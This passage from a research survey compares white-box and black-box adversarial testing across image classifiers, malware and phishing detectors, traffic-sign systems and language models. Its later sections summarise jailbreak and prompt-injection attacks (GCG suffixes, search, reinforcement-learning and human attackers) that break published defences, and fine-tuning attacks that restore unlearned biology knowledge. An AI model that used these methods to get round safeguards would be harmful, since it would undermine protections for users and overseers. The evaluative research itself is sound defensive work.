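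The success rate changes even more with the choice of surrogates. Against Swin-L, the white-box AutoAttack succeeds 25.98% of the time, while BASES succeeds 1.26% of the time with undefended surrogates. With defended surrogates, BASES succeeds half as often as AutoAttack. Anyone who had tested Swin-L only with undefended surrogates would have concluded that outsiders almost never succeed. The white-box figure overstated the threat from BASES, but it was a much safer basis for planning than 1.26%.

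BASES with defended surrogates also does about equally well against all four targets, although AutoAttack breaks ResNet18 twice as often as the others. One reason may be that the attacker has Swin-B, a close relative of Swin-L made by the same team with the same training method. This similarity may have cancelled out Swin-L's greater robustness.

To see why defended surrogates help against defended targets, Djilani and colleagues computed the gradients of each surrogate and target on 1,000 images. The defended targets' gradients aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. But defended surrogates made attacks on an undefended ResNet50 much less successful, with BASES's success rate falling from 81.08% to 17.94%. This matches the pattern Fenaux and colleagues found.

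One attack, LGV, gained almost nothing from a defended surrogate. It first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects ten or more versions along the way. When Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten of those versions, their robust accuracy was 0%, so the extra training had removed the defence. GHOST makes small random changes to the surrogate instead. Surrogates changed this way kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%, and GHOST's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%.

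Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness "could serve as a proxy for black-box robustness". Their data support this for choosing between an old defence and a much better one, but less well for choosing among the top models on a leaderboard, where the white-box gaps are small and the order can depend on the attacker's surrogate. Each published defence also gives attackers another defended model to use as a surrogate, so success rates measured with today's surrogates may soon be out of date.

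### Earlier comparisons of many defences

Eight of the nine models resist attacks only because of how they were trained. Older benchmarks include more varied defences, and their rankings change more.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 models, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, with 15 attacks. These included white-box attacks, transfer attacks, and query attacks that use either the model's scores or only its labels. Adversarially trained models were the most robust overall, and they kept their advantage against kinds of attack they hadn't been trained on. But randomised defences did relatively better against query attacks. A white-box ranking would therefore underrate these defences for a company worried mainly about query attacks, at least until attackers average out the noise.

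They also found that one defence can beat another at one limit on changes but lose at a different limit or after more attack steps. Liu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, describe two previous studies that disagreed after allowing changes of different sizes. One reported that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, and the other found no difference. Both teams therefore plot accuracy against the size of the change instead of reporting it at a single limit, ε. If a white-box ranking can reverse when only ε changes, we can't attribute every difference between white-box and black-box rankings to the attacker's access.

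Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, started from the opposite end. They chose nine defences whose designers had mostly concentrated on white-box tests, and attacked them without the weights. Their stronger attacker uses model extraction, as Papernot and colleagues did, but starts with some or all of the real training images. The attacks on the extracted surrogate use six standard gradient methods. Mahmood and colleagues measured how much each defence helped as

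$$A_i = D_i - V,$$

where $D_i$ is the defended model's accuracy under the attack and $V$ is the accuracy of an undefended network under the same kind of attack.

Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with all the training data. Seven also improved it by less than 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, but they were not the same seven. A defence called Buffer Zones did well on both. It runs several classifiers, each with its own secret image transformation, and rejects a picture unless they all agree. One version improved accuracy by 66.7 points against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, but it misclassified or rejected an extra 17% of unaltered images.

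Mahmood and colleagues ran no white-box attacks. But four of the nine defences they tested are among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, so we can roughly check whether white-box failure predicts black-box failure.

| Defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked | Effect against attackers without the weights |
|---|---|
| Ensemble Diversity, several networks trained to disagree on the wrong answers | Slightly worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, no real difference on Fashion-MNIST |
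| Error-Correcting Codes, which spread each label over many outputs | Mostly worse than no defence on CIFAR-10, 6.82 points better on average on Fashion-MNIST |
| k-Winner-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer | About the same as no defence, or slightly worse |
| The Odds are Odd, which adds noise to copies of an image and tests how the outputs shift | 19.3 points better on average on CIFAR-10, 2.32 on Fashion-MNIST |

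For three of the four defences, the white-box result also held for attackers without access to the model's internals. The result for k-Winner-Take-All is especially useful because its designers had claimed that it also made attacks from surrogate models less effective. Its gradient masking stopped white-box attacks in their tests but gave no protection against an attacker who used a surrogate's gradients.

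The fourth defence is a detector that white-box attackers can evade but that still hindered outsiders on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that detectors deprive outsiders of training data, since a rejected image returns no usable label. This benefit doesn't show up in a white-box test, and it wouldn't help against an attacker who already has a good surrogate.

They also leave out pure query attacks because they think a little random noise may stop them. So a defence that did well in these tests might still fail against an attacker with enough queries to average out the noise.

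### Malware and other inputs with rules

A white-box attack on a malware detector often changes the numbers the detector takes as input, such as the size of a section or a count of some feature. But an attacker needs a working file, and there is usually no way to turn the altered numbers back into one. They have to edit the file itself, then extract the numbers again to see the effect, so gradients may be of little use to a malware author even if they have the weights.

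Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training a model on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, protects it against realistic ones. They trained models for three tasks on unrealistic examples, then attacked them with methods that obey the rules of each domain. For comparison, they also trained models on the same number of realistic examples.

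| Task | Unrealistic attack (seconds per example) | Realistic attack (seconds per example) | Did unrealistic training protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting botnet traffic | PGD (0.12) | FENCE, which keeps traffic features consistent (0.95) | Yes |
| Classifying text | DeepWordBug, which misspells words (0.15) | TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms (0.7) | Partly |
| Detecting malware | PGD (0.002) | AIMED, which edits Windows programs (45.3) | No |

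The unrealistic malware examples were useless, and generating more of them didn't help. Yet unrealistic examples are most tempting for malware, because generating 10,000 with PGD would take 20 seconds, while generating 10,000 realistic ones with AIMED would take more than five days.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing where the two kinds of attack move an input. They measure whether the attacks move it in similar directions, and how far each one goes. For the distance they define an attack's "aggressiveness",

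$$\frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the altered input and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest genuine example that the model already puts in the class the attacker wants. A value near 1 means that the attack moves the input about as far away as a real example of that class.

The PDF scanner shows how the two kinds of attack can differ. PGD moved the malicious file from (0.60, 0.30) to (0.40, 0.50), a distance of 0.28. If the nearest harmless file is at (0.20, 0.70), a distance of 0.57, PGD's aggressiveness is 0.50. An attacker who can only add ordinary text can't lower the first feature and must raise the second one further. At (0.60, 0.80) the file scores −0.10 and passes. This attack's aggressiveness is 0.88, and the cosine of the angle between the two attacks' directions is 0.71, where 1 would mean the same direction. Training the scanner only on files like PGD's would therefore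 prepare it for smaller changes in a different direction than this attacker's.

The malware experiment showed the same effect on a larger scale. The unrealistic attack moved inputs in different directions from AIMED and by much smaller amounts. In the botnet experiment, the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved inputs in similar directions and by similar amounts, and training on the unrealistic examples, which takes less compute, worked.

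These results concern training defences rather than ranking them. Each task also had only one main realistic attack, so another malware attack might give a different result. The results still show a risk for white-box benchmarks outside image classification. A malware detector could score well by learning to resist the benchmark's gradient attack without becoming any harder for a malware author to fool.

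Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, scored each possible edit to a website by the effort it would take, where one unit is something a phisher could do within a day. Changing the links or the security certificate takes one or two units. Making a domain look old or popular takes four to eight, because it requires weeks or months. For each of 300 phishing sites that all four of their classifiers caught, they then searched for the set of edits that would make the site pass as legitimate with the least total effort.

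The median cost was two units for every classifier, from a simple linear model to large collections of decision trees, and at least about 80% of the edits changed three cheap features. The median was still two when the classifiers were restricted to eight features, most of them expensive to change. One of the eight was the state of the site's security certificate, which a phisher can fix within a day by getting a free certificate.

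Allagan and colleagues give a short proof of why the choice of classifier made no difference. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the detected sites can evade detection after one edit at the lowest cost, $c_{\min}$. Then the cost of evasion is at most $c_{\min}$ for at least that share, and if $\alpha$ is one half or more, the median cost is also at most $c_{\min}$. They infer that a defender has to change the features or the edit costs, and that a better classifier won't help. That goes further than the proof, because $\alpha$ depends on the classifier. All four classifiers they tested were ordinary ones, and one trained to resist low-cost edits might have a smaller $\alpha$.

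The attacker in this study knows roughly which features matter and has no access to the weights. But the search for the edits requiring the least effort could query the classifier without limit. A real phisher who can't do that might waste effort on edits that don't work, so the median of two units is a lower bound on the effort an outsider needs. White-box access would save the phisher some trial and error, but it wouldn't reduce the effort the edits themselves require.

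### Road signs and commercial cars

Road-sign researchers have also tested attacks on products. A company's sign-recognition system is a black box to them, and they have to print an altered sign and drive past it.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Without using the system's weights, the team designed changes to speed-limit signs that people would be less likely to notice. The signs consistently fooled the car's system in real driving conditions. This shows that such attacks can work outside the laboratory, but a test of one system can't establish how often they do.

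*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of these attacks on commercial systems. Earlier researchers had mostly tested their attacks on academic models, where the attacks could hide a real sign or make the model detect one that wasn't there. On commercial systems, some of these attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions. But they didn't carry over from one system to another, and overall success was much lower than the academic results had suggested.

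One likely cause, according to the study, is spatial memorisation, a feature common in commercial systems. Broadly, the system remembers a sign it has recognised at a particular place and doesn't classify each camera image in isolation. An attack's success rate on single images can therefore be very misleading.

If a car's system stores a sign once it has recognised it in any picture, signs become harder to hide and fake ones may become easier to plant. Suppose the car takes 20 pictures of a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of pictures has to work in all 20, so if the pictures were independent, it would succeed on only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of approaches. An attack that creates a fake sign needs to work only once, so it would succeed on 88% of approaches even if it fooled the classifier in just 10% of pictures. Successive pictures of the same sign are not independent,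 so the real figures would be less extreme, but the effects would be in the same direction.

The researchers who ran the commercial tests therefore designed new measures of success that account for this memory, and used them to reassess earlier attacks. White-box attacks would need the same correction. Someone who stole the classifier's weights could make the altered sign more effective in each picture, but would still have to overcome the memory, which is outside the classifier. A white-box test of the classifier alone can overstate the danger of a hidden stop sign and understate the danger of a fake speed limit.

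## Evidence from language models

An attacker with an image classifier's weights usually does better than one without them, so the white-box result gives at least a rough ceiling on what outsiders can achieve. In tests on language models, attackers who only send prompts and read the replies have often done better, breaking defences that resisted a standard gradient attack. The inclusion argument still holds, because someone with the weights can send prompts too. But having the weights makes a tester much less likely to find the best attack.

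### Why the weights help less

The standard gradient attack on language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on several hundred of the resulting strings and keeps the best one. Nasr and colleagues put the usual number of queries at 256,000 for a 20-token suffix (500 steps of 512 queries each). By comparison, a 1,000-step PGD attack on an image needs 1,000 gradient computations.

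The search also optimises a proxy for harm. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that nobody can write "harmful" as a loss function, because harm depends on context and people disagree about it. GCG therefore maximises the probability that the model's response opens by agreeing to the request. A model can open that way and then write something useless, so an attack can score well on this objective and still fail.

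People can attack a language model without a loss function, by inventing characters for it to play, spreading a request over a long conversation or using the tricks that con artists use on people. Rando and colleagues report that such attacks still beat automated ones at finding the worst inputs, whereas optimisation typically produces gibberish. Automated attacks do better against image classifiers, because no person can work out by hand which of 150,000 pixel values to change.

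The rules on what an attacker may change are looser too. Text has no natural ε, and language-model researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless with an image classifier because anyone can retrain one to be wrong.

Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that a strong attack may fool this judge as well as the target, so the judge records a successful attack as a failure. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge will also score well whether or not it works. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to advance the science should study narrow, formal problems, as image researchers did with small pixel changes. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a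 similar case and warns that the field may repeat the cycle of defences and refutations.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

MELON and Data Sentinel, the two hidden-check defences described earlier, were among twelve that Nasr and colleagues attacked for a study published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They distinguish three levels of access: the full weights, the model's output probabilities, and its final answers alone. They also use four kinds of attack:

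- Gradient attacks, for which they used GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks, sees how the target responded and what score it earned, and is updated to do better.
- Search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts and the best versions survive to the next round.
- People, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

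The table gives the automated results for the other ten defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the rest to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | What it does | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Over 95% |
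| RPO | Adds a safety prompt found by optimisation | Gradient; reinforcement learning | 96%; 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Search | Over 90% each |
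| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |

The reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero. Meta SecAlign's was 2% on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark for models that use tools, but that benchmark comes with a fixed set of attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran their search on it, the rate rose to 96%. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%.

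The attacks in those comparisons differ in whether they adapt to the defence. The search adapted without gradients, relying mainly on written feedback about what the target had done, plus the detector's confidence score when it attacked a filter. The reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ used more access, because their scores included the probability that the target gave to the attacker's preferred text, a number that an ordinary chatbot user wouldn't see.

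Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to what a criminal with a small budget would achieve. The researchers also caution against ranking the defences by these results, because they followed each defence's own test procedure and the procedures differed.

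People did better still, and the competition's entrants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of scenarios and defences where Nasr and colleagues compared the two directly, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the entrants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A collective success required only one entrant to succeed. If each of 500 people had only a 1% chance of beating a challenge, at least one would beat it 99.3% of the time. The result shows that working attacks existed in the 31% of cases where the search failed, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

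The entrants could also see the model's reasoning and tool use as it responded, which many commercial products hide, but they still had far less than white-box access.

### What "unreliable" gradients mean for the test

Nasr and colleagues judge gradient attacks on text to be "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three kinds of attack. Their own experiments provide little evidence about this, because they ran GCG, a gradient attack, against only one of the twelve defences, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. They base their judgement mainly on earlier studies, in which gradient attacks were slow, compute-intensive and sensitive to their settings. Chen and colleagues' experiment also supports this judgement, because using gradients to choose tokens roughly halved the success rate.

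If the judgement is right, the third premise of the case for white-box testing, that gradients make the search efficient, is weak for text. The first premise still holds, but the tester has to act on it. A tester who has the weights but runs only GCG has tried one unreliable attack. To learn what a well-informed attacker could do, they also need to run the search and reinforcement-learning attacks and have skilled people attack the defence.

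Attackers still benefit from having a model's weights, which give them exact probabilities and unlimited private attempts. Both help with most kinds of attack, including those that don't use gradients.

### Both kinds of attack on the same defences

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, described earlier, compares its trained black-box attacker with a version of GCG on the same models, with the same limit on responses. The table shows the share of 60 harmful requests for which an automated judge rated at least one response as clearly harmful.

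| Model | GCG, with the weights | Trained attacker, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with Latent Adversarial Training | 10% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B with Continuous Adversarial Training | 2% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 62% |

GCG performs reasonably well on the undefended models but nearly stops working on the defended ones, where the black-box attacker's success rate falls much less. Circuit Breakers reduced GCG's success rate from 53% to zero, but reduced the black-box attacker's by only 11 points. This is the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues described for images, and it is larger here than in most of the image examples.

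The two attacks also rank the three defences in opposite orders. The gaps in the right-hand column are small: 62% and 55% differ by only about four requests. But on 40 further requests, GCG again succeeded most often against Latent Adversarial Training (10%, compared with zero for the other two defences), while the trained attacker again succeeded least often against it (45%, compared with 53% and 72%). Someone who chose a defence by its GCG score would have rejected the one that best resisted the trained attacker.

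One possible explanation is that GCG optimises for an agreeable opening, and a defence can let the model open that way and then disrupt the rest of the reply. The trained attacker learns from how harmful the whole reply is, so it gets no reward for an agreeable opening alone. The table also compares this adaptive black-box attack with a white-box attack that nobody adapted to the defences. A better white-box attack would probably have closed much of the gap.

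When a person checked the black-box responses, the corrected success rate fell most for Circuit Breakers, so it may not be the weakest of the three defences. It was the strongest against another black-box attack, Jailbreak-R1, which succeeded on 13% of requests, compared with 22% for Latent Adversarial Training and 42% for Continuous Adversarial Training. The ranking of the defences therefore depends on the attack used, even when attackers have the same access.

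GCG couldn't be used on systems with a separate detector, because it needs gradients and they don't pass through the whole pipeline. The trained attacker still succeeded on 35% of requests when a detector checked the Circuit Breakers model's prompts and replies.

### Twenty attacks matched by access

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, compared a wider range of attacks but did not include the trained attacker. They ran 16 black-box attacks and four that need the weights on five open models, using the same 100 harmful requests and the same judge. The next table shows how often each undefended model gave a harmful answer to the plain requests and under the most successful attack of each kind.

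| Model | Plain request | Best black-box attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

The best white-box attack beats the best black-box attack on four of the five models, even though only four white-box attacks were tried, compared with 16 black-box ones. On Qwen3-8B, the best black-box attack leads by 19 points. An attacker with that model's weights could also run the black-box attack, so the true white-box figure for Qwen3-8B is at least 97%.

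On average, the white-box advantage disappears once defences are in place. Without defences, the average success rate on these five models was 36.8% for black-box attacks and about 42% for white-box attacks. Averaged over nine defences, the rates were 20.8% for black-box attacks and 20.9% for white-box attacks. These averages don't show how results varied between attacks and defences, and they include several attacks that no serious attacker would choose. They do show that the access an attack needs is a poor guide to how it will perform against a defended model.

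The defence RPO lowered the success rates of GPTFuzzer, a black-box attack, and IFSJ, a white-box attack, by 36.2 percentage points each. But it raised the success rate of GCG, another white-box attack, by at least 14.6 points. A company that tested RPO with only one of these white-box attacks would think it useful or harmful depending on which one it chose.

Hong and colleagues also found that an attack may fail because the model is weak rather than safe. Ministral-8B answered 55.2% of the harmful requests when asked plainly, but only 24.8% on average after a black-box attack rewrote them. Some of the attacks disguise a request as code or as pictures made of text characters, and the model often couldn't interpret the result. A more capable model with the same safety training might interpret the request correctly and comply.

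### How much depends on the judge and the budget

What the judge is shown can change a result more than the attacker's access does. Hong and colleagues had the same judging model grade one set of saved answers twice, so the attacker's access was the same both times. The judge rated 3% to 18% of the answers harmful when it was given the original harmful question as the user's request, and 83% to 94% when it was given the attacker's rewritten prompt.

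When an attacker uses a second language model to write prompts, the attack's success rate also depends on which model they choose. One such attack succeeded against Qwen3-8B 61% of the time with Vicuna-13B, an older model that never refused to help, and 42% of the time with GPT-5.2, a more capable model that refused 14% of the time. With a third model, the attack succeeded 27% of the time.

The number of attempts also matters. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios without using any weights. The attackers' first messages succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. When attackers could see earlier replies and try again over 15 rounds, the success rate rose to between 8.3% and 19.0%.

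Much of the increase could come from repetition alone, though Jain and colleagues treat it as evidence for adaptive testing. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and all scenarios are equally hard, at least one of 15 independent attempts will succeed 14% of the time. To measure what adaptation adds, the test would need a second attacker that made 15 attempts without seeing the replies.

Their results also show that a single ranking of models may not hold in every scenario. Attackers had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4.

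### The dispute over suffix transfer

A white-box attack on one model would be strong evidence about other models if its results carried over. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that GCG suffixes built on small open models also worked on others, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many readers concluded that anyone with an open model could write attacks against private ones.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this more widely. They built three suffixes on each of the same three groups of source models and tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers, and used a trained classifier to judge the answers, whereas Zou and colleagues had looked for refusal phrases.

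The suffixes carried over to some models, such as MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero. The developers of these three had used preference optimisation for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Suffixes also failed to carry over between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B in either direction, although they belong to the same family.

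The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, found little transfer to GPT-4, and say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. They accept that some suffixes may transfer to models trained with preference optimisation. They dispute that transfer is reliable, because most runs of GCG on such models produced no good suffix and the suffixes from any one source failed on most other models. The source models may explain the success with GPT-3.5. Vicuna, which was in all three groups, was trained on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, so it was already something like an extracted copy of the target.

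But a suffix can't transfer if it never worked on the model it was built for. When Meade and colleagues used GCG to build suffixes directly on Llama-2-13B, with full access to its weights, the share of harmful answers rose by only four percentage points on average. Two of the three suffixes they built on both Llama-2 models together produced no harmful answers from either. They take this as a sign that the models are very robust. But Chen and colleagues' white-box attack almost completely overcame Llama-2-7B, even with defences added. That attack built a new suffix for each request, which is easier than finding one suffix for 25 requests, and its success measure was more lenient. Even so, it seems likely that GCG was too weak to show how vulnerable these models were, and that the transfer results have the same limitation.

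The results of newer suffix tests mostly match those of Meade and colleagues. *Snare* (2026) compared three base models with versions adapted by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Suffixes built on a base model worked well on that model but never on its adapted version, and suffixes built on an adapted version almost never worked on the base model.

This result matters to the many companies that fine-tune a public model, but relying on it would be rash. The paper's purpose is to hinder suffix attacks, so its adapted models may have changed in ways that training for customer service wouldn't produce. An attacker could also fine-tune several copies of the base model and look for a suffix that works on all of them, as the Gmail researchers did with their surrogates.

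The study of the trained attacker also tested a model that had learned to write GCG-style suffixes for other targets. With 512 attempts per request, it succeeded on at most 25% of requests to undefended models and never on defended ones. The trained attacker transferred much better. Its developers reported that a version trained only on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests to GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed detector, compared with 85.0% for a version trained on GLM-5.3-Flash itself.

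A suffix is a fixed string that exploits details of one model, whereas a trained attacker can write a new prompt for each request and make many attempts. The trained attacker transferred best between models that were about equally robust. Versions trained on weak models did badly against strong ones, and vice versa. Fenaux and colleagues found much the same with defended and undefended image classifiers.

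### Forecasting attacks by changing the model

If gradients are a poor way to search for prompts, a tester with the weights could instead change the model itself. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* and examined whether the success of their tampering predicted the success of prompt-based attacks. This is the most direct test so far of whether results under full access predict results without it.

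The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight unlearning methods to try to remove its knowledge of biology that someone could misuse. They saved eight versions from each method during training and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then tried to bring the knowledge back, and measured success by the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing scores about 25%.

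Five of their attacks, including GCG, changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model:

- Two changed its internal values while it was running, one at the input layer and one deeper in.
- One deleted some of the weights, which is called pruning.
- One fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text.
- Two fine-tuned it on biology papers, either through LoRA or by changing all the weights.

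The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that only the team members from the institute had seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65.

A tester could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve. But this relies on an observed pattern, whereas the inclusion argument gives a guarantee. A successful prompt attack finds an input that makes the original model $f$ give the forbidden answer. Fine-tuning produces a slightly different model $f'$ that gives the answer in response to an ordinary question, and $f$ may have no input that does the same. A prompt may also retrieve knowledge that fine-tuning failed to recover. In the five exceptions in the Institute's test, a defender who trusted the estimate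 would have been too optimistic.

More often the estimate is too pessimistic. The table shows test accuracy for the best version from each method.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
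| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Against Representation Rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, the best prompt attack recovered two percentage points of accuracy and the best tampering attack recovered 40. The tampering result is the relevant one for a model that anyone can download, but it greatly overstates what these five prompt attacks could do to a model behind an interface that doesn't allow fine-tuning. A better prompt attack might recover as much as tampering did, since Circuit Breakers resisted GCG completely and then failed against other prompt attacks. That evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a test of refusals rather than unlearned knowledge.

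The tampering column also does little to predict which method resists prompts best. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the last two columns is close to zero (−0.16). Representation Rerouting is among the strongest methods against prompts but among the weakest against tampering. TAR looks best against tampering, but its training damaged the model so badly that the model's output was often not fluent.

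Gentler tampering gave better forecasts. Across all 65 models, the success of pruning, harmless fine-tuning and changes to the internal values tended to rise and fall with the success of prompt attacks. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning also tracked the Institute's attack, though less closely. When Che and colleagues predicted the strongest prompt attack's success from the results of four other attacks, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when they could include tampering. Allowing tampering raised the share of variation the prediction explained from about 59% to 69%.

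A plausible reason is that most of these methods hide knowledge without removing it. One step of fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one step is far too little to teach a model biology from scratch. If any small disturbance can bring the knowledge back, a model whose knowledge is easily recovered by pruning will probably also reveal it in response to a well-chosen prompt. Heavy fine-tuning recovers the knowledge from nearly every model, so it can't distinguish the fragile ones from the rest.

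The 65 models provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from eight methods and one base model, and versions saved from the same training run resemble one another. Che and colleagues also tested eight models trained to refuse harmful requests, which is closer to how companies protect chatbots, and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the prompt attacks, but with so few models there was no clear evidence that the success rates of tampering and prompt attacks were correlated. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of Cascade, a private attack by the company Haize Labs that uses several turns of conversation.
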